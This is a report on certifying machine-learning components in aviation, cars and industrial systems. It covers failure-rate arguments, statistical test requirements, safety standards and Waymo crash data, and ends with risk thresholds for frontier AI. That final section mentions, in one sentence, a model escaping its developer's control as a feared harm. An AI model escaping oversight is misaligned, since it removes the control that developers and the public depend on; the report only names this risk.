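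It is doubtful that the authorities would accept such an allocation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA gives no credit and no reduction in level simply because a learned part belongs to a larger system, and developers must meet the part's assigned level in full. The FAA gave Collins no relief either, although Collins's network was only one part of the software. A strict reading of EASA's rule would keep the network in the landing example at level A and so exclude it. On a looser reading, level C is the network's properly assigned level, and the rule only prevents developers from going lower. The committee's slides leave the question open for the draft standard because they don't specify whether the limit at level C applies before or after engineers allocate levels among items.

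Besides the lack of experience, another reason for caution is that nobody yet knows whether learning assurance at level C is worth as much as conventional assurance at level C. When engineers lower a conventional item from A to C because something else protects against its failure, they still know what level C provides.

EASA may soon relax its position slightly. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay about the proposed third issue, a component's level could be lowered by one if the component demonstrably makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The justification would be the component's benefit, not the presence of a monitor.

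The authorities do give credit for a pilot who can do a monitor's job, by treating the failure condition as less severe. The Collins function was at level D because a pilot can reject a bad altitude. That credit depends on pilots noticing bad advice. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

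Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make the general case for monitors in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that engineers who rely on a critical component should understand its behaviour almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. They contrast this with trying to assure the learned part itself, as learning assurance does. If they are right, better data and more tests will not be enough to bring a network to level A, and the effort is better spent on the systems around it.

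Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their approach is limited because a guard needs information about its surroundings, and often only machine learning can provide it. The landing monitor works because satellite signals and a survey give it the runway's position without a camera. A conventional program can't detect when the sign detector misses a temporary No Entry sign, because recognising the sign requires a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that both approaches are necessary. For guards that depend on machine learning, they suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in it, such as using several different systems and dividing the ODD into very small parts.

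Monitoring is easiest when the right answers are already known. ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, relies on precalculated data that are hard to fit into certified avionics. Neural networks can compress the data, but they introduce errors. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which saves memory and still guarantees correct data. With a finite table, for example, engineers can compare the network's output with every entry and store a correction wherever the two differ. The network then doesn't need to generalise, because engineers have checked every input it can receive.

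## Do learned components have failure rates?

Engineers can check every input to a component only when the number of possible inputs is limited. A camera on a taxiing aircraft hardly ever produces the same image twice, so developers test a network on a sample of images and count its mistakes, which gives a figure that looks like a failure rate. Aviation has declined to use such figures for software since 1982, and a trained network runs as software. The people writing the new rules therefore disagree about whether the figure belongs in a safety assessment.

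### A number for the network, none for the code around it

EASA thinks learned components do have failure rates. The second issue of its Concept Paper requires developers to choose performance metrics that also show how reliable the component is. Where the safety assessment has to be quantitative, these "performance metrics should provide a conservative estimation of the probability" of each way the component can fail. EASA concedes in a footnote that "relating the notion of probability in AI/ML with safety analyses is challenging" and needs further study.

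Aviation authorities had never asked for such an estimate for a conventional program. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to the system safety mailing list, Pai (2023) reported that the committee drafting ED-324 was already arguing over whether trained models have failure rates, and that opinions were divided much as they are over ordinary software. EASA had accepted in draft guidance that trained models do have failure rates. Pai thought this "contradicts their position" that software has no failure modes or failure rate.

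Two years later, the committee still had not fully settled whether learned components have failure rates. In their August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE call a deployed model either correct or incorrect, like other software, but also equate safety with meeting set performance thresholds. They treat only the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as failing at random. Yet a model can qualify as "correct" with open problem reports, which record known, uncorrected faults.

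EASA argues for a number partly because aviation already works with uncertain ones. Data on hardware failures are often too imprecise for accurate estimates, so engineers calculate cautiously, and EASA wants the same caution with learned components. Any quantitative assessment has to include the effects of randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or wrong labels. It does not have to cover uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, for example because no training image shows a wet sign at dusk. EASA deals with that uncertainty through learning assurance.

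This resembles the older division between random failures, for which engineers estimate a probability, and systematic failures, which they try to prevent through a controlled development process. But the two are harder to separate in a neural network than in a pump and its controller. A tester who counts missed signs can't easily tell which misses come from noise and which from a gap in the training data. If the test images have the same gap, the count won't include the misses it causes.

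Pai applies both policies in a 2025 fault tree for the detector of No Entry signs. A missed sign is a basic event with a probability. Two conventional programs decide whether to send the warning and display it to the pilots, and a mistake in either could also suppress the warning. Pai leaves those mistakes out of the tree, as the recommended practice requires, and acknowledges that including the network's mistakes departs from convention.

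### The share of inputs it gets wrong

The number itself is easy to define, because a network with fixed weights is either right or wrong about each input. Pai defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) × Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, Pr(x) is how often x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. In other words, it is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, weighted by the operational profile.

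Machine learning researchers have long used the same quantity under the name generalisation error. A model's generalisation error is its average loss, or penalty per output, over the inputs and correct answers it will meet in use. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the share of wrong answers, so Pai can prove in a few lines that generalisation error equals failure probability. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody knows the full operational profile or the right answer to every possible input, but the error rate on a representative test set is an estimate of it.

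The same reasoning can start from other common measures. Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025), in *AI Safety*, respond directly to EASA's provision. They connect a yes-or-no classifier's performance metrics to its failure mode so that engineers can set safety requirements on those metrics.

The definition doesn't depend on learning, and it fits the invented pump program equally well. DO-178B rejected numerical requirements because nobody could estimate such a probability with enough confidence, not on the grounds that it was meaningless.

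The wording is therefore contradictory, as Pai noticed, but the reasons behind it conflict less. Testers can count plenty of failures in a network that misses one image in ten, but they may find none in a finished level A program. A network's mistakes are also harder to remove than a wrong line of code, because retraining the network to correct one misread image may make it misread others.

### Six detections out of twelve

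Pai's detector shows how a safety target becomes a requirement on a network. The failure condition is classified as minor, which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the same system had allotted missed signs a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai starts from that figure and halves it, because an average flight passes two such signs, which gives a target of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

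The network has roughly 1.2 seconds to detect the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, and the network must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The network processes twelve images in those 1.2 seconds, and a simple rule confirms the sign if it appears in at least six of them, consecutive or not.

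The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If each image has the same miss probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of that is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. Pai sets p at 0.1. The formula then gives about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows.

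| Miss rate per image | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 400 times lower |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Four times lower |
| 0.124 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Equal |
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻³ | Twenty times higher |

A network that is wrong on a tenth of its images can thus be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000. But doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a missed sign almost eighty times as likely. The result also depends on the formula. An earlier analysis of the system by Dmitriev and colleagues used a different probability distribution and a rule that needed five detections, and it allowed a miss rate of 0.19. Under Pai's formula, that rule and miss rate fall short of the target by a factor of two.

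The voting rule is also a compromise. If one detection were enough, the system would hardly ever miss a sign but would raise many false alarms. Suppose the network wrongly sees a sign in 1% of images of an empty taxiway, and its errors are independent. Requiring one detection would then raise a false alarm in 11% of sets of twelve images, while requiring six would raise one in about a billion sets. Pai analyses only scenes that contain a sign, and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false alarms.

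### Misses that come together

All these figures assume that errors in the twelve images are independent. But the images are taken about a tenth of a second apart, and the aircraft moves only a metre and a half between them. If low sun or dirt on the lens hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all of them, so twelve images are no better than one. The chance of missing the sign is then 0.1, which is 500 times the target, although the miss rate per image has not changed. Much weaker correlation between images can also push the miss rate above the target. If something makes the network miss the sign in every image on just one approach in a hundred, the system misses at least one sign in a hundred, which is fifty times the target. To meet the target, such approaches have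 to be rarer than one in 5,000.

Pai concedes that the network's answers are not independent, because the images are correlated, but argues that independence is assumed only to set the requirements. A network that always detects the sign is the best case, one that always misses it is the worst, and random behaviour lies in between. Pai concludes that requirements derived from random behaviour are the "tolerable worst-case" and meet the target by construction. Developers must later verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences of images and may not rely on the formula.

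The first half of this defence is weak. Independent misses are not the worst case for a given miss rate, as the factor of 500 shows, so a network can meet the requirement on single images and still fall far short of the target. The second half is sound, because the target of 2 in 10,000 is also on Pai's list of requirements to verify. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss. The requirement of 0.1 per image is then a goal for training the network, and the approaches supply the safety evidence.

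Such a test would quickly expose a false assumption of independence. If the network missed images independently at a rate of 0.1, it should miss seven or more of the twelve in only one approach in 20,000. If testers saw this several times in the first thousand approaches, they would know that the misses came in clusters.

Without that test, someone could use the formula to justify almost any failure rate. Suppose a faster camera took 36 images in the same 1.2 seconds, and the rule required 18 detections. If the network were still wrong on a tenth of its images, the calculated chance of missing a sign would fall to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would satisfy aviation's strictest limit, but the extra images would show the same scene with the same sun in it, so the network could fail on all of them for the same reason. Engineers made a similar mistake when they multiplied the failure rates of separately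 written programs. They had more reason to assume independence, because programmers such as Knight and Leveson's students had worked separately.

### What the average hides

A failure probability is an average over everything the component will encounter, so a component with a good average can still fail often in some conditions. Suppose a network misses 5% of images in good light, when 90% of taxi operations take place, and 55% at dusk, when the other 10% do. Its average miss rate is 10%, exactly what Pai requires. Even with independent misses, the system would overlook about one sign in two million in good light and more than half of them at dusk. Over all taxi operations, it would miss about one sign in 19, more than 260 times the target.

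EASA warns that these errors are averages and asks developers to take that into account. Its suggested procedure includes looking for regions of the operational design domain (ODD) where errors are unusually frequent, then limiting the component's use there or protecting it by other means. In the example, the developers could exclude dusk from the ODD or collect more dusk images and retrain the network.

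Finding such regions takes far more data than measuring one average. The invented ODD described earlier for the sign detector had 15,625 combinations of conditions. Pai calculates that estimating the average miss rate once takes about 26,000 independent images. An equally precise estimate for every combination would take more than 400 million. Developers will have to combine conditions that they think are similar, and the dangerous region could be a small part of one of the combined groups.

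The average also changes with the operational profile. If an airline moves its aircraft to northern airports for the winter, and the share of taxi operations at dusk rises from 10% to 30%, the system will miss about one sign in six instead of one in 19. Pumps also wear faster under some conditions, but engineers usually know which ones. They may not know that dusk matters to a network until they look for it.

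Pai deals with this by treating the miss rate as constant only while the distribution of inputs stays stable. Developers therefore have to describe the ODD carefully and consider the period over which they state the probability. Pai would also include abnormal inputs, such as distorted images, in the ODD. A network's failures on these inputs would then count towards the same failure probability as its ordinary mistakes, but someone would have to estimate how often each kind of distortion occurs.

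EASA's safeguards against unfamiliar inputs help only in part. EASA expects developers to detect inputs from outside the ODD and to keep the aircraft safe when they occur. Detection may be simple when the inputs are a few sensor values, but it is much harder for images. In the example, it wouldn't help at all, because dusk is inside the ODD and has only become more common. EASA's requirement to keep assessing safety with data from service is more useful here, if someone notices the missed signs. The warning system doesn't record the signs it misses, so an airline would have to find them by comparing its taxi routes with a map of the signs.

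### How far test results carry

Even with a stable profile, developers only ever see a sample. A generalisation bound limits how far the true error is likely to be from the error they measured. Pai uses a standard one, Hoeffding's inequality. If a test set has n independent images, the chance that the measured and true error rates differ by more than ε is at most

δ = 2e^(−2nε²)

which means that developers need at least n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) images. The system meets its target with a true miss rate of up to 0.124, and Pai requires a measured rate of at most 0.1. The difference is 0.024. Pai halves it for safety, which gives ε = 0.012, and accepts a one-in-1,000 chance that the test is misleading. The result is 26,393 images.

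Here too, the images must be independent. A team could collect 26,393 images in about 2,200 approaches by taking twelve per approach, but neighbouring images would be nearly identical. To be safe, it would have to take one image from each of 26,393 approaches, preferably at many airports and in all the weather the ODD includes.

This bound holds only if the developers fixed the network before they used the test images. It doesn't apply directly to the error on the training images, because the training procedure chose the weights to fit those images. A bound based on training data has to allow for all the networks that training could have produced. The simplest way is to multiply δ by the number of possible networks. A small network with a million weights of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so this bound would require about 19 billion independent images for the same tolerance.

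Tighter bounds exist, but loose ones are a practical problem for anyone who has to turn them into safety margins. Suppose a network misses 9% of the test images, and its developers can only show that the true rate is no more than five percentage points higher. They then have to assume a miss rate of 14%, which is above Pai's limit of 12.4%, even if the network is good enough. If a bound forces developers to use margins that are too high, EASA suggests restricting the learning process further, which can give a stronger bound, or changing the design of the system.

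EASA expected its provisions on bounds to benefit from MLEAP, a research project on generalisation, data completeness and model robustness. The project delivered its final report in May 2024, two months after the Concept Paper. In September 2026, EASA still described these three topics as central to making AI assurance feasible.

### Why the targets have to be modest

Hoeffding's inequality quickly becomes useless for rare failures. Pai points out that the number of test cases grows with the square of the precision required, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. Pai suggests that other statistical methods could require fewer cases if their assumptions hold. The table compares the inequality with the zero-failure rule, again with a one-in-1,000 chance of being misled.

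| Failure probability to be shown | Test cases by Hoeffding's inequality, if the measured rate is half the limit | Test cases if none may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 66 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 380 million | 35,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 150 billion | 690,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 billion |

The figures in the middle column are so large because the inequality holds for any bounded quantity and doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Exact methods for counting rare events would need fewer than 200,000 cases for the second row. But no method does much better than the figures in the last column unless developers bring in confidence from another source, as the conservative Bayesian methods do.

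Pai's target is achievable, because a team could collect 35,000 approaches to signs from recordings made on a few dozen busy aircraft. Showing that a component meets the limit for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, is harder but conceivable. At 95% confidence, this requires 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which a hundred airliners fly in a year. An airline could run the component on those flights without letting its output affect the aircraft, then compare that output with the correct answers afterwards.

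Even if the authorities lift their present ban on learned components at levels A and B, the amount of testing required will still be an obstacle. For a catastrophic failure condition, a neural network needs the same three billion failure-free test hours as any other program, and its developers must also show that the sunlight, weather and airports in those tests were representative of those in later use.

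## What have road-vehicle and industrial standards done about learned components?

Driverless taxis already rely on learned components for decisions that could kill someone, a use EASA would not yet allow in an aircraft. Carmakers therefore needed rules sooner than aircraft makers did. The main safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, was adapted from IEC 61508, which makers of industrial equipment still use.

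### Harm with nothing broken

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate of random failures, which at ASIL D should be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The standard has no such figure for software, but as in IEC 61508, its tables rate development techniques as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the level.

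In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay and colleagues checked which of these techniques still worked for machine learning. A significant part applied directly. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through a program together, because nobody can read a neural network that way. Some techniques concern only how programmers write code and don't apply to a learned component. Even a technique that applies may reveal little, as with structural coverage of a neural network. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) traces this to the fact that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

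ISO 26262 also leaves a gap because it deals with faults, and some accidents don't require any part to break. In one, on 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. The car didn't brake until a fraction of a second before it hit her. Uber had disabled the braking system Volvo installed, in favour of its own.

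ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs when a function works as built but performs too poorly, such as a camera that can't pick out a pedestrian against low sun, or when its specification omits something that matters. Carmakers therefore have to deal with a missed sign whether or not it counts as a failure, which lets them avoid the dispute in aviation over that question. This kind of harm can also occur without machine learning. The A320's ground spoilers at Warsaw, for example, did what their requirements specified.

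### Numbers inside an argument

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds rules for AI in road vehicles to both standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a learned component that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. The developers first decide where ISO 26262 applies unchanged and where they must adapt it. They then assign safety requirements to the "AI system", the part of the car that contains one or more AI components, and show that the system meets them.

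According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 mainly calls for processes to manage the risks of learned components, including their unpredictable behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. The paper proposes a monitor that detects when a learned component has gone wrong and puts the vehicle in a safe state. Developers could then assure the monitor under ISO 26262. Like the landing monitor for aircraft, this method works only if someone can build a monitor that recognises the component's mistakes.

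UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) observed that the draft explained what developers had to argue but not how. According to the draft's preface, conformance didn't guarantee a safe vehicle. The draft was meant to give different assessors the same way to check whether a safety case was thorough.

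AMLAS, a method from the University of York, supplies more of the "how". Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages, which can be followed for a network that finds road signs:

1. The developers establish what the car uses the network for and how its mistakes could cause harm.
2. They turn the car's safety requirements into requirements on the network, for example on how far away it must recognise a stop sign.
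3. They set requirements for the data and check the data against them.
4. They train the network and justify how they did it.
5. They test it on images it has not seen.
6. They check that it still meets the car's safety requirements once installed.

Each stage has a template for part of the safety case. If the tests show that rain hides too many signs, the developers may go back, tighten the requirements and collect more images of rain.

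Paterson and colleagues distinguish the claim that a network is safe from the claim that it is reliable or performs well. Suppose a car on a motorway correctly recognises a stop sign that applies only to the exit, but treats it as applying to the motorway. The car may brake hard in fast traffic, even though a simple recognition score would count the sign as correctly recognised. Two networks with the same error rate can therefore pose very different risks.

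| Document | Main source of confidence | Where numbers come in |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Process graded by ASIL | Failure rates of hardware |
| ISO 21448 | A search for conditions in which the function performs too poorly | Targets for tests and trial driving |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Process for AI, added to that of ISO 26262 | Tests of the AI system against its safety requirements |
| UL 4600 | Safety case | Whatever measurements support the argument |
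| AMLAS | Safety case built during development | Tests of the network against its safety requirements |

A safety case can include measurements without depending on a single failure rate, but readers may not be able to tell how much risk remains. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, recommend combining qualitative arguments with quantitative evidence, but they concede that it is often unclear what level of risk such an argument has established. Determining that level tends to depend on expert judgment, and the industry had not then agreed on which methods were sufficient. Some researchers have tried to calculate an overall confidence figure for a safety case, but this requires a confidence figure for each part of the argument, and those figures are also subjective.

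### What IEC 61508 has said about AI

IEC 61508's software tables include an entry called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which engineers have sometimes taken for a ban on AI. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) note in *AI at work* that the 2010 edition marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. However, another part of the same standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults.

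Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, point out that the entry is about a control system that uses AI to respond to its own faults, which would make the system unpredictable. A neural network that carries out the safety function itself isn't correcting a fault. On this reading, the table doesn't forbid such a network, but it gives no method for assuring one.

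One proposal is to give the neural network part of the allowance for random failures. Suppose a SIL 2 function is allowed to fail dangerously once in a million hours, and its hardware uses 40% of that allowance. The network could then make a dangerous mistake about once in 1.7 million hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence would take five million hours without such a mistake.

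By the definitions used for pumps and programs, the network's mistakes would still be systematic. Braband and Schäbe treat them as random because they are predictable on average, but they are predictable only if the training data are representative and the model suits the problem. They illustrate the danger with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual summary statistics are the same for all four to two decimal places, but a straight line fits only one of them properly. Another follows a curve, and in a third a single stray point distorts the fit. A low average error therefore does not prove that a model has learned the right rule. Assessors would have to examine the model itself, and Braband and Schäbe demonstrate this only on a very simple example with one input.

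*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that rules of the form "at this SIL, use these measures" can hardly be carried over to machine learning. It proposes instead that developers choose measures for each system and argue in an assurance case that those measures are sufficient.

### Six uses and three classes

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It contains guidance but no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI by how a safety system uses it:

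| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions, as with some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, where automated decisions are possible |
| B2 | Used only during development, with no automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
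| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. For class I, engineers can use existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but engineers can identify methods to fill the gap. For class III, nobody yet knows methods that would reduce the risk enough. A component can contain more than one class. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

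At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, and the AI may keep learning in service. At every other level, a class III component has no accepted route, and learning has to stop before use. The scheme requires the same level of safety whether or not a system uses AI.

Developers thus have a strong incentive to claim level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) claims it for a system that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. A separate, conventional system handles emergency shutdown, so a wrong prediction can't prevent a shutdown. But TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If operators wait because of a reassuring forecast, the shutdown system may have to act more often, which is a case for level C. Level C would require the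 AI to stop learning before it went into use.

### A network that is the controller

Ladkin objects to how TR 5469 describes AI. According to TR 5469, an AI system usually combines a model, which holds knowledge about the task, with an algorithm that uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm contains little knowledge of the application's goals, so engineers can often treat it like an ordinary software library and assure it under IEC 61508.

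This doesn't fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural network helped the pilot keep control when some control surfaces no longer worked. In such a system, Ladkin's "model" is a representation of the aircraft and its surroundings, and the network is in the controller that acts on it. The controller issues commands instead of predictions, and a wrong command can cause harm directly, so the controller can't be treated like a software library. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 doesn't adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

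The report's text partly resolves the objection. It gives a prediction only as an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges. Engineers could also call the controller's trained network the model and the code that runs it the algorithm, and the description would then fit a controller with fixed weights fairly well. A network that adapts in flight is harder to accommodate. TR 5469 allows learning in service only at level D, so it offers no way to assure such a network as part of a safety function. Ladkin also complained that the report defined neither "model" nor "algorithm". The published text defines "AI model" but not "algorithm".

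### New editions, still unfinished

TR 5469's successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, the first part of TS 22440 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that guard an AI system, and for AI used to develop either. Engineers are to use it alongside existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period on its draft closed on 11 April 2026. The paper on hydrogen still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

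The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition will distinguish more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" a component has achieved, meaning how well its development guards against systematic failures. That should make phrases like "SIL 4 software" less confusing.

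The new software part also has an annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that phrase refers to programs that engineers configure with data, such as tables of settings, so the annex may have little to do with machine learning. According to TR 5469, the committee has been reviewing the old entry on AI fault correction.

### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

Driverless cars are the best test so far of whether a learned system's safety can be measured in use. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the American rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that. If the cars' death rate were similar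 to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs nearly a hundred deaths.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
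|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Death alone | No separate comparison | No separate comparison | Too few miles |

The comparisons in the top three rows are settled for the places where Waymo drives. The figures imply that Waymo had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even allowing for luck, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for three crashes is about nine, less than a sixth of the human figure.

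Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data so that others could repeat the work. It adjusted the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

The results are less certain when the data are divided by city or type of crash. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but at the human rate it would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A driver of average safety would have a 15% chance of having none. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, while front-to-rear crashes with injuries were 48% rarer. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag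 inflated, compared with thirteen expected for human drivers, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Deaths remain too rare to compare. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would have caused about three over Waymo's distance. Cars that were no safer would have a one-in-five chance of at most one death. Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in that calculation, but those miles are enough only if nobody dies. (An assessor with good prior reasons to trust the cars could accept fewer, as the Bayesian calculations showed.)

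These rates are measurable because the target is modest and the fleet is large. If human drivers average 20 miles per hour on such streets, they have a crash with serious injuries about once every 240,000 hours. That is about 4,000 times as often as aviation allows a single catastrophic failure condition. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A crash rate below this average in Phoenix doesn't show how the cars would perform on icy roads or how they compare with a careful driver.

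### Miles driven by older software

Waymo has repeatedly changed its software and hardware over its 271 million miles. It combines the miles from all versions because dividing them would leave too few per version for firm conclusions. Recent versions account for a larger share because the fleet has grown. The total is good evidence about how Waymo's service has affected road safety, but weaker evidence about its latest software.

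A bad release could easily go unnoticed in the total. Suppose one release was no safer than human drivers and drove five million miles before Waymo replaced it. It would probably cause about one crash with a serious injury. Waymo's total would rise from three such crashes to four, and its rate would still be 93% lower than the human one.

Waymo could instead restart the count with each release, as Littlewood advised for corrected programs. A release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, from that record alone, that it has such crashes less often than human drivers. At five million miles a week, this would take about three weeks, which is feasible if Waymo updates the software less often than that. The same test for deaths would take more than a year, and the software would almost certainly change in the meantime.

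Waymo therefore tests each new software release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, driving and operation before approving it, rather than relying on the crash record. In a safety case, the company explains why it considers those tests sufficient, and it later uses crash statistics to check that judgment.

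## Should frontier AI developers set numerical limits on risk?

A driverless taxi has one task, and its developers can compare its crash record with that of human drivers. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, has neither advantage. People use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and run long projects on other computers. There is little or no history from which to calculate a rate for the harms that worry governments most, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a model escaping its developer's control.

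Some researchers still want to borrow numerical limits from older industries. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether AI developers should have limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. They cite aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, and British nuclear regulators, who consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

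### Compute, capability and risk

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A developer might decide not to release a model if doing so would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Some laws also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in a stricter category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

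Compute is easy to measure but predicts harm poorly. Capabilities predict it better, although the danger also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to cause harm and how well their targets are defended. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and capabilities to trigger safeguards. They consider risk the best basis for decisions in theory, but too hard to estimate reliably for now.

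A risk threshold must also specify which hazards and what period it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. For AI, a twelve-month period would fit the business year, but it could exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

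Regulators in other industries also don't share a single limit that AI developers could adopt. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the frequency that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Developers who copied the most lenient regulator would allow 100,000 times as much risk as those who copied the strictest.

### The case for limits and the case against

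Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because they apply to harm itself. If developers express cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, they can put their safety work where it prevents the most harm. Capability thresholds for the two fields might allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues also argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Regulators who limit risk also don't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which could soon be out of date.

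But all of this depends on the estimates, and there are few past incidents to base them on. Researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

A binding limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and a calculation with many steps makes that easy. Suppose an attack has six steps, and an analyst puts the chance of success at each step 30% too low. No single error is conspicuous, but the estimated chance of the whole attack succeeding is 88% too low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that none of them controls the result.

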